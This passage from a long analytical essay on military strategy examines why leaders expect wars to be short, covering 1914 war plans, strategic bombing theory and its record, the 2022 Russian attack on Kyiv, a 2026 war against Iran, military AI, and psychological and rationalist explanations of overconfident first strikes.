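*Imagined War* (2025), a survey by the historian David Morgan-Owen for 1914-1918-online, extends the argument beyond Germany. He concludes that military and political leaders in every major power lacked a consensus that the war would be short, and that many were pessimistic about both its length and its cost. He also separates belief in the offensive from the expectation of a short war, which the idea of a "cult of the offensive" tends to join. Almost every officer believed in seizing the initiative, but he could still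 expect a long war. Foch was enthusiastic about attack, yet he wrote that modern wars between nations would absorb all their resources.

Morgan-Owen argues that Joffre's attacks in August 1914 were limited offensives rather than a bid for a decisive victory. On this account, they were meant to hold German troops in the west while Russia invaded East Prussia, and the French and Russian offensives together were supposed to persuade Germany to negotiate. In Delbrück's terms, this is a strategy of exhaustion that relies heavily on battle. Joffre nonetheless looks like a follower of the cult of the offensive, because he declared in 1912 that the French army knew no law but the offensive and his attacks in 1914 brought heavy losses. He refused to explain his intentions, partly to protect his authority, so historians have had to reconstruct them from his actions and the alliance with Russia.

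Russian planners had once meant to retreat, give up territory and finish mobilizing behind their eastern fortresses. From about 1911 they moved toward an early offensive because they wanted to relieve France and because Russian Poland was exposed. They wanted a quick success against Austria-Hungary, but they tended to assume that both Russia and Germany could sustain a long war. General Alekseev thought a drawn-out struggle in the east would be dangerous for the Germans.

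Although there was no consensus that the war would be short, some people on the Allied side did expect an ally to win it quickly. British observers had great hopes of the Russian army, the "steam-roller". Some in France and Russia thought British sea power would end the war within four months by cutting Germany off from overseas trade.

According to Morgan-Owen, the British were less hopeful about their own navy. Another historian, Nicholas Lambert, has argued that they expected rapid results from economic warfare. Morgan-Owen replies by listing what the government did in August 1914. It insured merchant ships against war risks, steadied the stock market, bought sugar to prevent shortages and began to requisition millions of tons of shipping. Most of these measures would also have made sense in a six-month war. The Admiralty's orders for destroyers and submarines are better evidence for his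 view, because the yards could not begin some of them until December and none would enter service before mid-1915.

Lord Kitchener, the new war secretary, predicted a war of at least three years, and the cabinet let him raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915. The historian Bernadotte Schmitt wrote in the late 1950s that people had not taken Kitchener's prediction very seriously, but Morgan-Owen is struck by how little anyone argued about raising the army. Ministers who were sure of peace by the new year would hardly have agreed so easily. Their decision is good evidence of what they expected once they had to think about it. They made it only after Britain had entered the war, so it does not show that they had prepared beforehand.

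The documents offer little evidence that Allied planners generally believed the war would be short, and rather more that they failed to prepare for a long one. A long war favored the Allies, so they were not gambling as Germany was. Britain in particular had good reason to want the war to last, since its army was small and its resources would take years to mobilize.

The countries that joined later are evidence that a government could choose war without expecting it to be short. Italy, Bulgaria and Romania all entered after seeing what the fighting was like. Each may have hoped that its own entry would tip the balance and end the war soon, but none could have supposed that modern wars were usually short.

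### "Over by Christmas"

The most familiar evidence for the illusion is the British phrase "over by Christmas", which concerns the public rather than the planners. The standard study is Hallifax (2010), *‘Over by Christmas’*, on British popular opinion in 1914. Drawing on it, Morgan-Owen reports that the phrase arose in the summer and autumn of 1914 as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted. People who used it this way were probably trying to shame those men, and may have had no opinion about how long the war would last. Some volunteers feared that they would miss the fighting. Morgan-Owen suggests that others hoped for a short war as a way of coping with what they had volunteered for.

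Other traces of public feeling are just as hard to interpret. German soldiers chalked "From Munich through Metz to Paris" on their train in August 1914, but the slogan includes no date. The great rush of British volunteers came almost a month after the declaration of war, because until then few people saw any immediate danger to Britain. *…it may take long, very long…*, a post on the blog Samizdata, reproduces a warning of a long war that the military correspondent of *The Times* published on 3 October 1914. This was after the Battle of the Marne, when a long war was much easier to foresee.

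Public and staff opinion could also diverge, so neither can be inferred from the other. Most Germans remembered the war of 1870 as ending in triumph at Sedan, and celebrated the battle every year. The General Staff's plans had to take account of the fighting that continued through the following winter. Many officers shared the popular memory, which may help explain why some of them expected a short war when their own chief did not.

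### What would settle the dispute

The largest gap in the evidence is what Bethmann Hollweg believed in July 1914, and who had told him. The Hamburg Institute says he risked the war in reliance on the General Staff's martial assurances. If those assurances included a short war, then the man whose decision mattered most held the illusion, and he got it from soldiers who did not fully share it. If Moltke instead told him what he had told the kaiser in about 1905, the chancellor was gambling too. At the end of July Moltke did warn him in writing that the war would ruin the civilization of most of Europe for decades. That hardly suggests a six-week campaign, but Moltke was describing the destruction and did not say how long the war would last.

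A record of their conversations that month would help, as would a staff paper for the chancellor estimating the length of the whole war and not just the campaign in France. Such a paper would most likely have been in the army archive, which was destroyed. The officers who wrote about the plans between the wars were mostly trying to shift the blame for the defeat, so their claims about what everyone had expected are weaker evidence. Bavaria had its own war ministry and envoy in Berlin, and reports like the one Van Evera quotes are a more promising source.

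If the War Ministry refused Moltke's stockpiles because officials were confident of an early peace, their belief caused the failure to prepare. But if they mainly wanted to save money, they might have refused even while expecting a long war. Stein gives grounds for both explanations. The ministry doubted that a beaten country would fight on, but it also took orders from chancellors who were trying to hold down military spending.

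## Bombing and precision strikes as knockout blows

The German planners of 1914 had to beat the French army before they could reach anything behind it. After the war some airmen argued that bombers could fly over the trenches on the first day and attack the cities, factories and ministries that kept an army in the field. If they were right, Clausewitz's case against the single blow was weaker, because it depended on much of a country's strength being out of reach when a war begins.

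### Douhet and the bomber

Giulio Douhet (1869–1930), an Italian officer, made the argument most fully in *The Command of the Air* (1921, extended in 1927). Like Bloch, he thought modern firearms favored the defender on the ground, but he believed aircraft favored the attacker. He reasoned that the sky is too large to patrol, so a defender needs fighters near every possible target, while the attacker can send all his bombers to one.

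Douhet therefore wanted Italy to put its money into a bomber fleet that would strike first. The bombers would begin with the enemy's airfields and aircraft factories. Once the enemy could no longer fly, they would attack its cities, with explosives to break open the buildings, incendiaries to burn them and poison gas to keep the firemen away. Douhet estimated that ten aircraft carrying two tons of bombs each could destroy everything in a circle 500 meters across. He expected civilians to rise up and demand peace within days, perhaps before their army and navy had finished mobilizing.

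His theory depends on a physical claim, that bombers can get through and do this much damage, and a political one, that people who suffer enough will make their government surrender. Later evidence counts much more strongly against the political claim.

### The British forecasts

British officials took the physical claim seriously enough to calculate how many people would die. German airships and aircraft had dropped roughly 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War, killing about 1,400 people and injuring about 3,400, or some 16 casualties a ton. Two daylight raids on London in the summer of 1917 had been much deadlier than the rest. The Air Staff gave them extra weight and in 1924 settled on 50 casualties a ton, of whom 17 would die. It then multiplied:

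expected casualties = tons of bombs dropped × casualties per ton

In 1924 the imagined enemy was France, and the Air Staff forecast 1,700 dead and 3,300 wounded on the first day, which corresponds to 100 tons of bombs at 50 casualties a ton. By 1937 the imagined enemy was Germany, and planners expected a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, according to Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). At the same casualty rate, this implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists advised the government that mental breakdowns would outnumber physical injuries by three to one.

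The Blitz killed about 43,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. Bombing killed about 60,000 in almost six years of war, including the victims of the flying bombs and rockets of 1944–45. The planners had forecast ten times that many deaths in two months.

Most of the error was in the assumed casualties per ton. German aircraft dropped some 18,000 tons on London in the main raids of the Blitz and killed about 20,000 people there. That is little more than one death per ton, while the Air Staff had assumed 17. It had based its rate largely on two raids that caught crowds in the street with little warning. By 1940 people had shelters, sirens and a blackout, and many had left. The rate also doesn't stay fixed as bombing continues, because later bombs often fall on streets that earlier ones have emptied or wrecked. The Germans also needed eight months to drop something near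 the tonnage the forecasters expected in two. The forecasters had expected a wave of mental breakdowns as well, but it did not occur.

In the 1930s the potential victims overestimated the first blow, as the attacker had in 1914. Germany had built its air force mainly to support its army, and in 1938 its bombers could barely reach London from German bases. The British had no way to test their forecasts of deaths from bombing, and an official who forecast too few risked far more blame than one who forecast too many. The Air Staff also had an interest in high forecasts, because fear of bombers helped it argue for a bomber fleet of its own.

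An exaggerated fear of a knockout blow has different consequences from exaggerated faith in one. The fear led the British government to issue gas masks to most of the population and to move about 1.5 million people out of the cities in September 1939. Some of these preparations helped to keep the death toll down, but they cannot account for most of the large gap between forecast and actual deaths. Ministers also had the forecasts in mind when they gave way to Hitler at Munich in September 1938. Historians disagree about how much the forecasts mattered compared with the weakness of the army and the public's wish for peace.

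### What the bombing of Germany and Japan achieved

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey was the largest study of what bombing had done. The American government set it up in November 1944. Its staff of more than 1,000 followed the armies into Germany to inspect factories, read company records and question officials. The Allies had dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe. The survey estimated that these had killed at least 300,000 German civilians and destroyed or badly damaged 3.6 million homes, about a fifth of the total.

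The survey called Allied air power decisive in western Europe, but the campaign it described was not a knockout blow. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944, when it was about three times as high as in early 1942. In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, which planners had identified as something all German industry depended on, but the survey found no measurable effect on war production. Attacks on synthetic fuel plants worked far better. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons in the spring of 1944 to 17,000 tons in September, and German aircraft and tanks began to run short of fuel. By then the Allies had been bombing for four years and had won control of the air over Germany.

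The survey's staff interviewed about 3,700 German civilians in the summer of 1945 to study morale. Bombing had made people tired, frightened and doubtful of victory, but most had kept working while there was work to do. They lived under a police state that punished defeatism, and they still needed their wages and rations. Douhet had assumed that despair would lead civilians to revolt, but in Germany it did not.

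Japan is the strongest evidence for Douhet's theory, because it surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of the year even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration of war. Several historians doubt this, because much of what Japanese leaders told their interrogators suggests otherwise. The survey was also not wholly independent. The historian Gian Gentile has argued that American airmen, who wanted a separate air force, shaped its questions. Whether or not the survey was right, the surrender followed more than a year of bombing, a blockade that had cut off most imports and the loss of the Japanese navy.

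Nuclear weapons later made bombing even more destructive than forecasters in the 1930s had predicted, since a single aircraft could now kill as many people as a long campaign. Some early Cold War strategists considered using them to disarm the enemy in one strike (*The Future of War*, The American Interest, 2017). Such a strike would have had to destroy nearly every enemy nuclear weapon at once, because the few that survived could still ruin the attacker's country. Both superpowers put missiles in submarines largely to make a disarming strike impossible.

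### Pape on when bombing works

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape asked when bombing makes a government give in while it could still fight on. He compared more than thirty air campaigns from the First World War to 1991 and studied five in detail: Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He sorted the attackers' strategies into four kinds:

- punishment, which hurts civilians;
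- risk, which raises the damage step by step and threatens more;
- denial, which makes the enemy's military plan unworkable;
- decapitation, which kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces.

Pape found that bombing sometimes worked by denial but hardly ever otherwise. Civilians did not take to the streets and force their government to yield in any of the campaigns. Vietnam gives the clearest contrast, because the same attacker bombed the same country with different results. From 1965 to 1968 the communists fought mostly as guerrillas, who needed few supplies, and the bombing won no concessions. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy guns that depended on fuel and ammunition. Bombing helped to halt that offensive, and a settlement followed in January 1973. Bombing still did not win the war for the United States, although an opinion article in The National puts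 the total dropped at more than 7.5 million tonnes, over three times the American total for the Second World War.

In 2001 Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested Pape's theory statistically on campaigns up to 1999 and reached a similar result. Bombing was more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were vulnerable to it, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

Thirty-odd campaigns is a small sample, and armies were also fighting in most of them, so Pape had to judge how much the bombing contributed to the result. His sample may also make bombing look weaker than it is, because governments that would give in to bombing may give in to the threat of it, leaving the more stubborn ones to be bombed. In 1999, after his book appeared, Serbia pulled its troops out of Kosovo following a NATO air campaign without a ground invasion, though the campaign took 78 days and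 many NATO leaders had expected it to take only a few.

### Warden's five rings

John Warden, an American air force colonel, had a different plan for bypassing the army. He pictured an enemy state as five concentric rings, with leadership at the center, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, then transport and other infrastructure, then the population, and finally the armed forces. Earlier commanders had to fight their way in from the outermost ring, but aircraft with accurate bombs could begin at the center. Warden wanted them to hit the vital targets in every ring within hours or days, before the enemy could repair anything. He thought a state without orders, power or communications would be paralyzed, so its army would hardly matter.

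This version avoids some of the objections to Douhet, because it does not depend on terrorizing civilians into revolt and needs far fewer bombs. But it assumes that the enemy is a system that stops working when its center does. Echevarria identified the same assumption in Clausewitz's center of gravity.

Warden got his chance in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. His staff drew up a plan, called Instant Thunder, to attack 84 targets in six days. Charles Horner, who commanded the coalition's air forces, thought it neglected the Iraqi army. He sent Warden back to Washington but kept several of his officers, who turned the plan into a much larger campaign. The bombing began on 17 January 1991. Ground forces attacked on 24 February and stopped after 100 hours, when Kuwait had been freed.

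Warden's supporters saw the war as proof of his theory. Within days the bombing had blacked out Baghdad and broken up Iraq's air defenses, and the coalition lost remarkably few soldiers. According to The Cipher Brief's *Winning Battles, Losing Strategy*, the war strengthened the belief that precision weapons and modern command systems had fundamentally changed warfare.

The details fit Warden's theory less well. An official American study of the air war, directed by Eliot Cohen, found that more than half of the coalition's strikes were against Iraqi ground forces and only about 2 percent against leadership and communications. Saddam Hussein kept giving orders throughout, and most of his troops stayed in Kuwait until the ground attack. Warden could reply that few strikes are needed when weapons are accurate. Even so, the war mainly tested bombing an army in the desert, which Pape calls denial.

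Iraq's army was not destroyed either. Biddle, Winter-Levy and Zhukov (2026) calculate in *The Myth of Military Victory In Modern Wars Today* that Iraq lost at most 50,000 killed and 75,000 wounded out of more than a million men. More than 800,000 survived, and days after the ceasefire Iraqi troops crushed an uprising in the south. Saddam stopped fighting because the coalition wanted Kuwait and was willing to leave him in power.

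In the 1990s American strategists wrote of a "revolution in military affairs", in which speed, sensors and accurate weapons would decide wars quickly. In *The Counterrevolution in Strategic Affairs* (2011), the British historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman compared these claims with the experience of Iraq and Afghanistan in the following decade. The United States had become dominant in regular warfare but was then caught unprepared by insurgents. In 2003 it took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent most of the next nine years fighting in Iraq. General Merrill McPeak, who headed the American air force during the 1991 Gulf War, later remarked that air power had historically "over-promised and under-delivered" (quoted in *The American Way of Losing Wars*, The American Conservative, 2026).

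### Kyiv, February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and aimed its main attack at Kyiv. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues, in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (2022), report that the Russian plan allowed ten days for the invasion and called for annexation by August. Many outsiders also expected a quick Russian victory. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Niall Ferguson, in *The Iran Stalemate* (2026), recalls that he, like most Western intelligence agencies, assumed Ukraine would be overrun.

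Hamel calls Russia's opening attack a failed decapitation. Missiles hit radars, airfields and air defenses in the first hours. The same morning, Russian helicopters landed a few hundred paratroopers at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, where transport aircraft were supposed to bring in more troops for a rush on the government. Ukrainian troops counterattacked and shelled the runway, and the transports never landed. Russian ground forces took the airport the next day, but by then they had lost surprise. The columns moving south from Belarus had to use a few roads through forest and marsh. They backed up for about 60 kilometers, ran short of fuel and came under heavy artillery fire. At the end of March Russia announced it would scale back operations near Kyiv, and by 2 April its troops had left the region.

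Almost everything the attack was meant to remove survived. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, his ministers and generals kept working, and much of the air force and air defense had moved shortly before the missiles arrived. In *The Age of Forever Wars*, Freedman (2025) concludes that three assumptions behind the Russian plan proved wrong within days: that Russian speakers would welcome the invaders, that the Ukrainian government lacked legitimacy and would fall easily, and that Western help would amount to little.

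Friction caused some of the failure, and a luckier landing at Hostomel might have put Russian troops in Kyiv's government quarter. That might not have ended the war. Ukraine had a large army outside the capital and a population willing to fight, so capturing Kyiv might have gained Russia no more than capturing Moscow gained Napoleon. Russia did better in the south, where it seized a wide strip of land leading to Crimea, most of which it still holds.

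Russia then turned to wearing Ukraine down. RUSI's *Four Years On* notes that by January 2026 a war expected to last days had gone on longer than the Soviet war against Nazi Germany. In October 2026, Biddle and colleagues could see no endgame for either side.

### Iran, February to December 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day, according to The National, President Donald Trump declared that the war would last about four weeks and end in regime change. He sent no ground troops. Ferguson admits he felt confident only that the war would be short.

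The first day went far better for the attackers than the first day at Kyiv had gone for Russia. An Israeli airstrike in Tehran killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The opening strikes also killed the defense minister, the chief of the general staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. American forces reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the opening phase. Because the attackers killed so many of Iran's leaders at once, this is a cleaner test of Warden's theory than Iraq or Ukraine.

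Iran kept fighting after Khamenei's death. An interim council took over the next day, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba later succeeded him. Iranian forces struck back within hours. American army investigators called their attacks on bases in the region the most intense sustained air assault on American forces since the Second World War, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). American and allied forces shot down most of the missiles and drones, but one drone reached a command post in Kuwait undetected on 1 March and killed six soldiers. Iran also attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. According to The National, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had allegedly persuaded Trump that Iran would not close the strait.

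By early June the attackers had carried out about 13,000 strikes, but Iran still had 70 percent of its prewar ballistic and cruise missiles and 75 percent of its launchers. These figures come from Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026), which summarizes an essay by Shashank Joshi, then defense editor of *The Economist*. Nobody outside Iran can count missiles in tunnels exactly, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the strikes to have disarmed Iran.

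The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed, the United States blockaded Iran's ports, and in early May American and Iranian forces clashed again in the strait. In June the governments signed a memorandum of understanding and sent delegations to Switzerland to negotiate an end to the war, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz crossings nearly triple, Marine Traffic and Kpler data show* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July. In October the American administration was considering using its most powerful non-nuclear bomb, which would have let it declare a definitive victory, according to Drudge Retort's *Securing a Military Victory Is Not Easy*.

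On 4 December 2026, more than nine months after the first strikes, the war had not ended. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the American blockade had turned back 163 vessels. Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, and the British navy's monitoring center had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November. The American military maintained that the shipping lanes were open, but oil still cost over 30 percent more than before the war. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement and could end the war very quickly.

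The attackers set out to change Iran's regime in about four weeks, and after forty weeks they have not done it. Iran has nevertheless lost its leader, dozens of senior officials and a great deal of equipment, and the American military estimated in November that the blockade had stopped more than $30 billion of oil exports. Since the summer the United States has relied mainly on the blockade, which is a strategy of exhaustion.

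### Three explanations of the pattern

Freedman thinks military planners are drawn to short wars because nobody can make a case for knowingly starting a long one. They therefore judge a new technology by how fast it might win battles and pay less attention to whether it will help secure a lasting peace. He argues that force can still work, and works better when the political aim is limited, as in the 1991 Gulf War. Russia, he suggests, might have succeeded in 2022 if it had concentrated on the Donbas, in the east, rather than the whole country.

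Joshi puts more weight on the technology. He thinks satellites, sensors and drones have made the battlefield transparent to both sides, so the networks that guide precise strikes also expose the attacker's expensive equipment to cheap weapons. Control of the air is less useful than it was, because aircraft above about 4,000 meters now have little effect on the fighting below. Israel controlled the air over Lebanon but still had to clear villages on foot. According to Small Wars Journal, his essay also warns against treating the number of targets hit as progress.

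Biddle and colleagues go further and call military victory a myth. They define victory as leaving the enemy no meaningful choice but to accept the victor's terms, and argue that no modern war has ended this way. In wars between states since 1815, the losing side had lost a median of 8 percent of its forces when it gave up, and less than 10 percent in two-thirds of cases. Only Paraguay, in its 1864–70 war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, lost more than 90 percent. In Delbrück's terms, nearly every modern war has ended by exhaustion, because the loser could have fought on but preferred to settle.

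The figures do not count against quick victories in general. If losers usually give up after losing less than a tenth of their forces, a first blow could end a war without destroying very much. To do this, the attacker has to know which losses will persuade the enemy and what terms the enemy would accept. Governments also often mean less by a quick victory than Biddle and colleagues do. They want the enemy to agree to their demands soon, which has happened several times.

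### Short operations that met their aims

Freedman himself gives examples, including the war of June 1967, in which Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in the first morning. In 1971 India defeated Pakistan in 13 days, and Bangladesh became independent. Britain retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982 within about ten weeks of losing them. The American Conservative, which is critical of American strategy, counts Grenada, Panama and the Gulf War of 1991 as victories.

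More recently, *The world this week* records that Azerbaijan captured Nagorno-Karabakh, an enclave it had disputed with Armenia since the Soviet collapse, after about a day of fighting in September 2023. Nearly all of the Armenian population fled. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. In *حدود القوة الأميركية*, the Arabic version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, William McRaven (2026) praises the raid's speed and daring but criticizes the war on Iran. McRaven once commanded all American special operations forces and oversaw the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

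A critic of Freedman and Joshi can fairly say that long wars attract more attention than short ones, and that nobody has counted how many attempted knockout blows have succeeded. Without such a count, Kyiv and Tehran don't prove that the odds are always poor. Even if they are, a government with bad alternatives may have reason to try, as Schlieffen believed he had. That defense is weaker for the United States in 2026, because not attacking was far less risky for it than Germany thought holding back would be in 1914.

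The successes share features that the attacks on Ukraine and Iran lacked. Most of the attackers used ground troops and wanted something they could take and hold, such as a province or an island. The defenders could not easily raise new forces, and allies did not rescue them in time. The attack on Nagorno-Karabakh was hardly a first blow, because Azerbaijan had already beaten the Armenians there in a six-week war in 2020 and had blockaded the enclave for nine months. In Venezuela the Americans removed one man, and his vice-president took over with the rest of the government in place. In Iran they wanted to bring down the system of government as well as its leader.

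How much a first blow can reach therefore still matters, as it did for Clausewitz, and aircraft have extended that reach less than Douhet and Warden hoped. The right conditions may well occur again. Rebecca Lissner and Warden (2026), in *Ukraine and the New Way of War*, say that short, decisive wars remain possible, and give as examples a Chinese seizure of Taiwan and a Russian thrust into the Baltic states. (The second author, John Kawika Warden, is not the air theorist.)

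### Military AI

Artificial intelligence has revived the hope of a quick victory. Freedman describes supporters of AI who expect it to let armed forces assess a battle, choose a response and carry it out within seconds. The enemy would have no time to react, and even the winning side's commanders might barely follow what was happening.

In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, doubts that such gains would bring victory. Gunpowder and aircraft changed war only after armies reorganized around them, and the armies that did so did not always win. Both sides in Ukraine use drones to wear each other down. Lindsay also expects AI to make forces harder to coordinate, because a military that can make predictions more easily needs more data and more human judgment to use them. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has made war quick so far, but they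 are weaker as a forecast, because they come from systems that speed up parts of an army and leave people to run the rest.

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, Michael O'Hanlon argues that wars often begin when an aggressor thinks a new technology has given it a fast and fairly easy way to win. His examples include the Schlieffen Plan, Douhet's bombers, Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022. He worries that AI could encourage this belief by speeding up operations and attacks on command systems, so that a government might think it could remove the enemy's leaders in one stroke.

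The German example is weaker than O'Hanlon suggests, because he attributes the plan to overconfidence when it was partly a gamble by men who doubted it. A government could use military AI in the same way, as a desperate chance to act before a rival catches up. O'Hanlon accepts that rapid victories sometimes happen, and warns only that a partial lead in AI will not make one predictable. A government with that lead would find it hard to check whether an attack would bring a rapid victory, because it cannot test one on the rival's real command system without starting the war.

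## Why attackers overestimate the first blow

A government cannot test an opening attack in advance, so it has to act on an estimate. The Russian estimate before the attack on Kyiv and the American one before the attack on Iran were far too optimistic. Many writers blame overconfidence for such errors, while others point to the interests of armies or to the secrets enemies keep from each other. Some failed attacks may not have rested on a bad estimate.

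### Overconfidence

In the best-known experiment on overconfidence and war, from 2006, the political scientist Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and other colleagues had people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, lead imaginary countries in a wargame. As Kahneman and Renshon describe it in *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the players first ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds, they divided their country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash reserves, and could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. The researchers paid them to take part and promised a bonus for winning, which a player could do without attacking anyone. Players generally overrated their chances, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to, although this link was statistically significant only for men.

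The experiment's main strength is that Johnson's team recorded what the players expected before they fought. Historians usually have to infer a leader's optimism from a war that went badly. But a correlation doesn't show that overconfidence caused the attacks, since some people may enjoy both boasting and fighting. The players also had no staff to correct them and little to lose.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon examine seven biases found in experiments unrelated to war, and argue that nearly all of them favor hawks. If a leader hears one hawkish adviser and one dovish one, these biases make the hawk's case more persuasive than it should be.

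The bias most relevant to a first blow is what psychologists call positive illusions. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. People starting small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, though only about a third of such businesses succeed. People also exaggerate their control over events, so each side in a contest tends to believe that the result depends mostly on its own actions, even when it depends just as much on the opponent's. A planner who thinks this way will focus on his own timetable and give too little thought to how the enemy will respond to the first blow.

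Most of the other biases on the list make war more likely but don't make victory look easier. For example, people attribute an enemy's hostile acts to his character rather than his situation, and they distrust an offer because a rival made it. An article in American Heritage objects that such suspicions are sometimes correct. Kahneman and Renshon wrote that every government in 1914 thought itself less hostile than its adversaries, and the article replies that some were right. Kahneman and Renshon concede that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision.

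Professional experience does not seem to remove overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

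These officials were too certain, but not necessarily too hopeful. Someone who is 90 percent sure that an attack will fail, when the evidence supports only 60 percent, is also overconfident in Friedman's sense. Another of his results comes closer to explaining hope. Statements to which the officials gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points. At the high end of the scale the error was 33 points, so the officials leaned toward believing whatever statement they were judging. If the same is true of war plans, a staff that asks whether the enemy will collapse within a month will get a more hopeful answer than one that asks whether the enemy will still be fighting.

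Friedman measured quick judgments in a survey, and people take more care over a real decision. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman also found that two minutes of training substantially reduced overconfidence among the officials he surveyed. Overconfidence may be easy to correct in people who make many forecasts and learn the results, but a leader who starts one or two wars in a lifetime gets hardly any practice.

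McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that institutions and public opinion do little to restrain the biases of the personalist rulers who lead many new nuclear powers. One of these biases is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take even when similar tasks have taken much longer.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) tested whether the disasters that overconfidence can cause would make it die out. It used a computer model in which imaginary states compete for resources. Overconfident states came to dominate because they attacked more often and took chances that cautious states passed up. The result depends on rules the modelers chose, including the penalty for a failed attack, but it gives a reason why leaders might not have learned from history to be more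 modest.

### What armies want from a plan

In 1984 Jack Snyder and Barry Posen, two American political scientists, published books that traced offensive plans to armies themselves. An attacker chooses the time and place of the first battle, so his staff can plan it in detail and make the enemy respond, while a defender has to improvise. Offensives also justify larger forces and budgets, and a quick victory supports the officers' claim that they should run wars without civilian interference. Förster's argument that German officers were protecting their place in society is a version of this theory.

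On this account, a plan can be too optimistic even if none of its planners is overconfident by temperament. Officers who need an offensive plan look for assumptions under which it would work. If the plan requires the enemy's reserves to arrive on the twentieth day, the staff has an interest in finding evidence that they will.

Military planners and politicians may both favor a short war. The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* describes planners who offer what their available means allow, and cabinets that want to solve a hard problem without sacrificing too much. If the army can sustain only six weeks of fighting, the cabinet is likely to receive a plan for a six-week war, and neither the planners nor the cabinet has a strong reason to ask what happens if the war lasts longer.

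Warnings within an army can also fail to influence its decisions. *Self-Deception and the 'Conspiracy of Optimism'* (Vandepeer, 2019) discusses the British force that occupied Kabul and was destroyed on its retreat in 1842. Lieutenant Vincent Eyre, one of the few survivors, wrote that senior leaders had ignored warnings before the disaster, in which some 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 civilians died. This was an occupation rather than an opening attack, but leaders can ignore a planner's doubts about a first blow in the same way.

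The theory's weak point is that armies often argue against war. John Mearsheimer (2018) recalls in *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about his book of the same name, that German generals kept Hitler from attacking France soon after Poland fell in 1939 because they doubted they could win. The French army between the wars also preferred a defensive doctrine. Elizabeth Kier has argued that this was because parliament had cut conscription to one year, and officers thought men with so little training could not carry out an offensive. The theory therefore explains the content of war plans better than it explains why governments decide to use them.

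### Hidden strength

Both explanations so far assume somebody is reasoning badly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who reason well would ever fight. War destroys lives and money, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would have produced.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. War would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and each side's losses would be 0.1, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

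The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, it wants a share of at least 0.7. If B puts A's chance at 40 percent, it will concede no more than 0.5. This disagreement could come from overconfidence or from private information, since each government knows things about its own forces that the other does not.

Private information doesn't fully explain war, because both sides would gain by sharing it. Fearon argues that each side also has a reason to mislead the other. A weak state exaggerates its strength to get better terms. A state planning a surprise attack has to hide its strength, because revealing the plan would spoil it. A plan is therefore less useful as a bargaining threat the more it depends on surprise.

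Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. He had better information, because Japanese intelligence had studied the Russian forces in the region closely, while few foreigners knew how much the Japanese army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Russians saw no need to make real concessions to a country they thought too weak to attack, and Japan could not correct them without giving away its plan. Japan attacked and won, so the defender had made the serious misjudgment.

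Governments also misjudge how willing their enemies are to fight. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Germany could not tell from the warning alone whether Russia would fight, because Russia would have had every reason to issue it even if it meant to back down.

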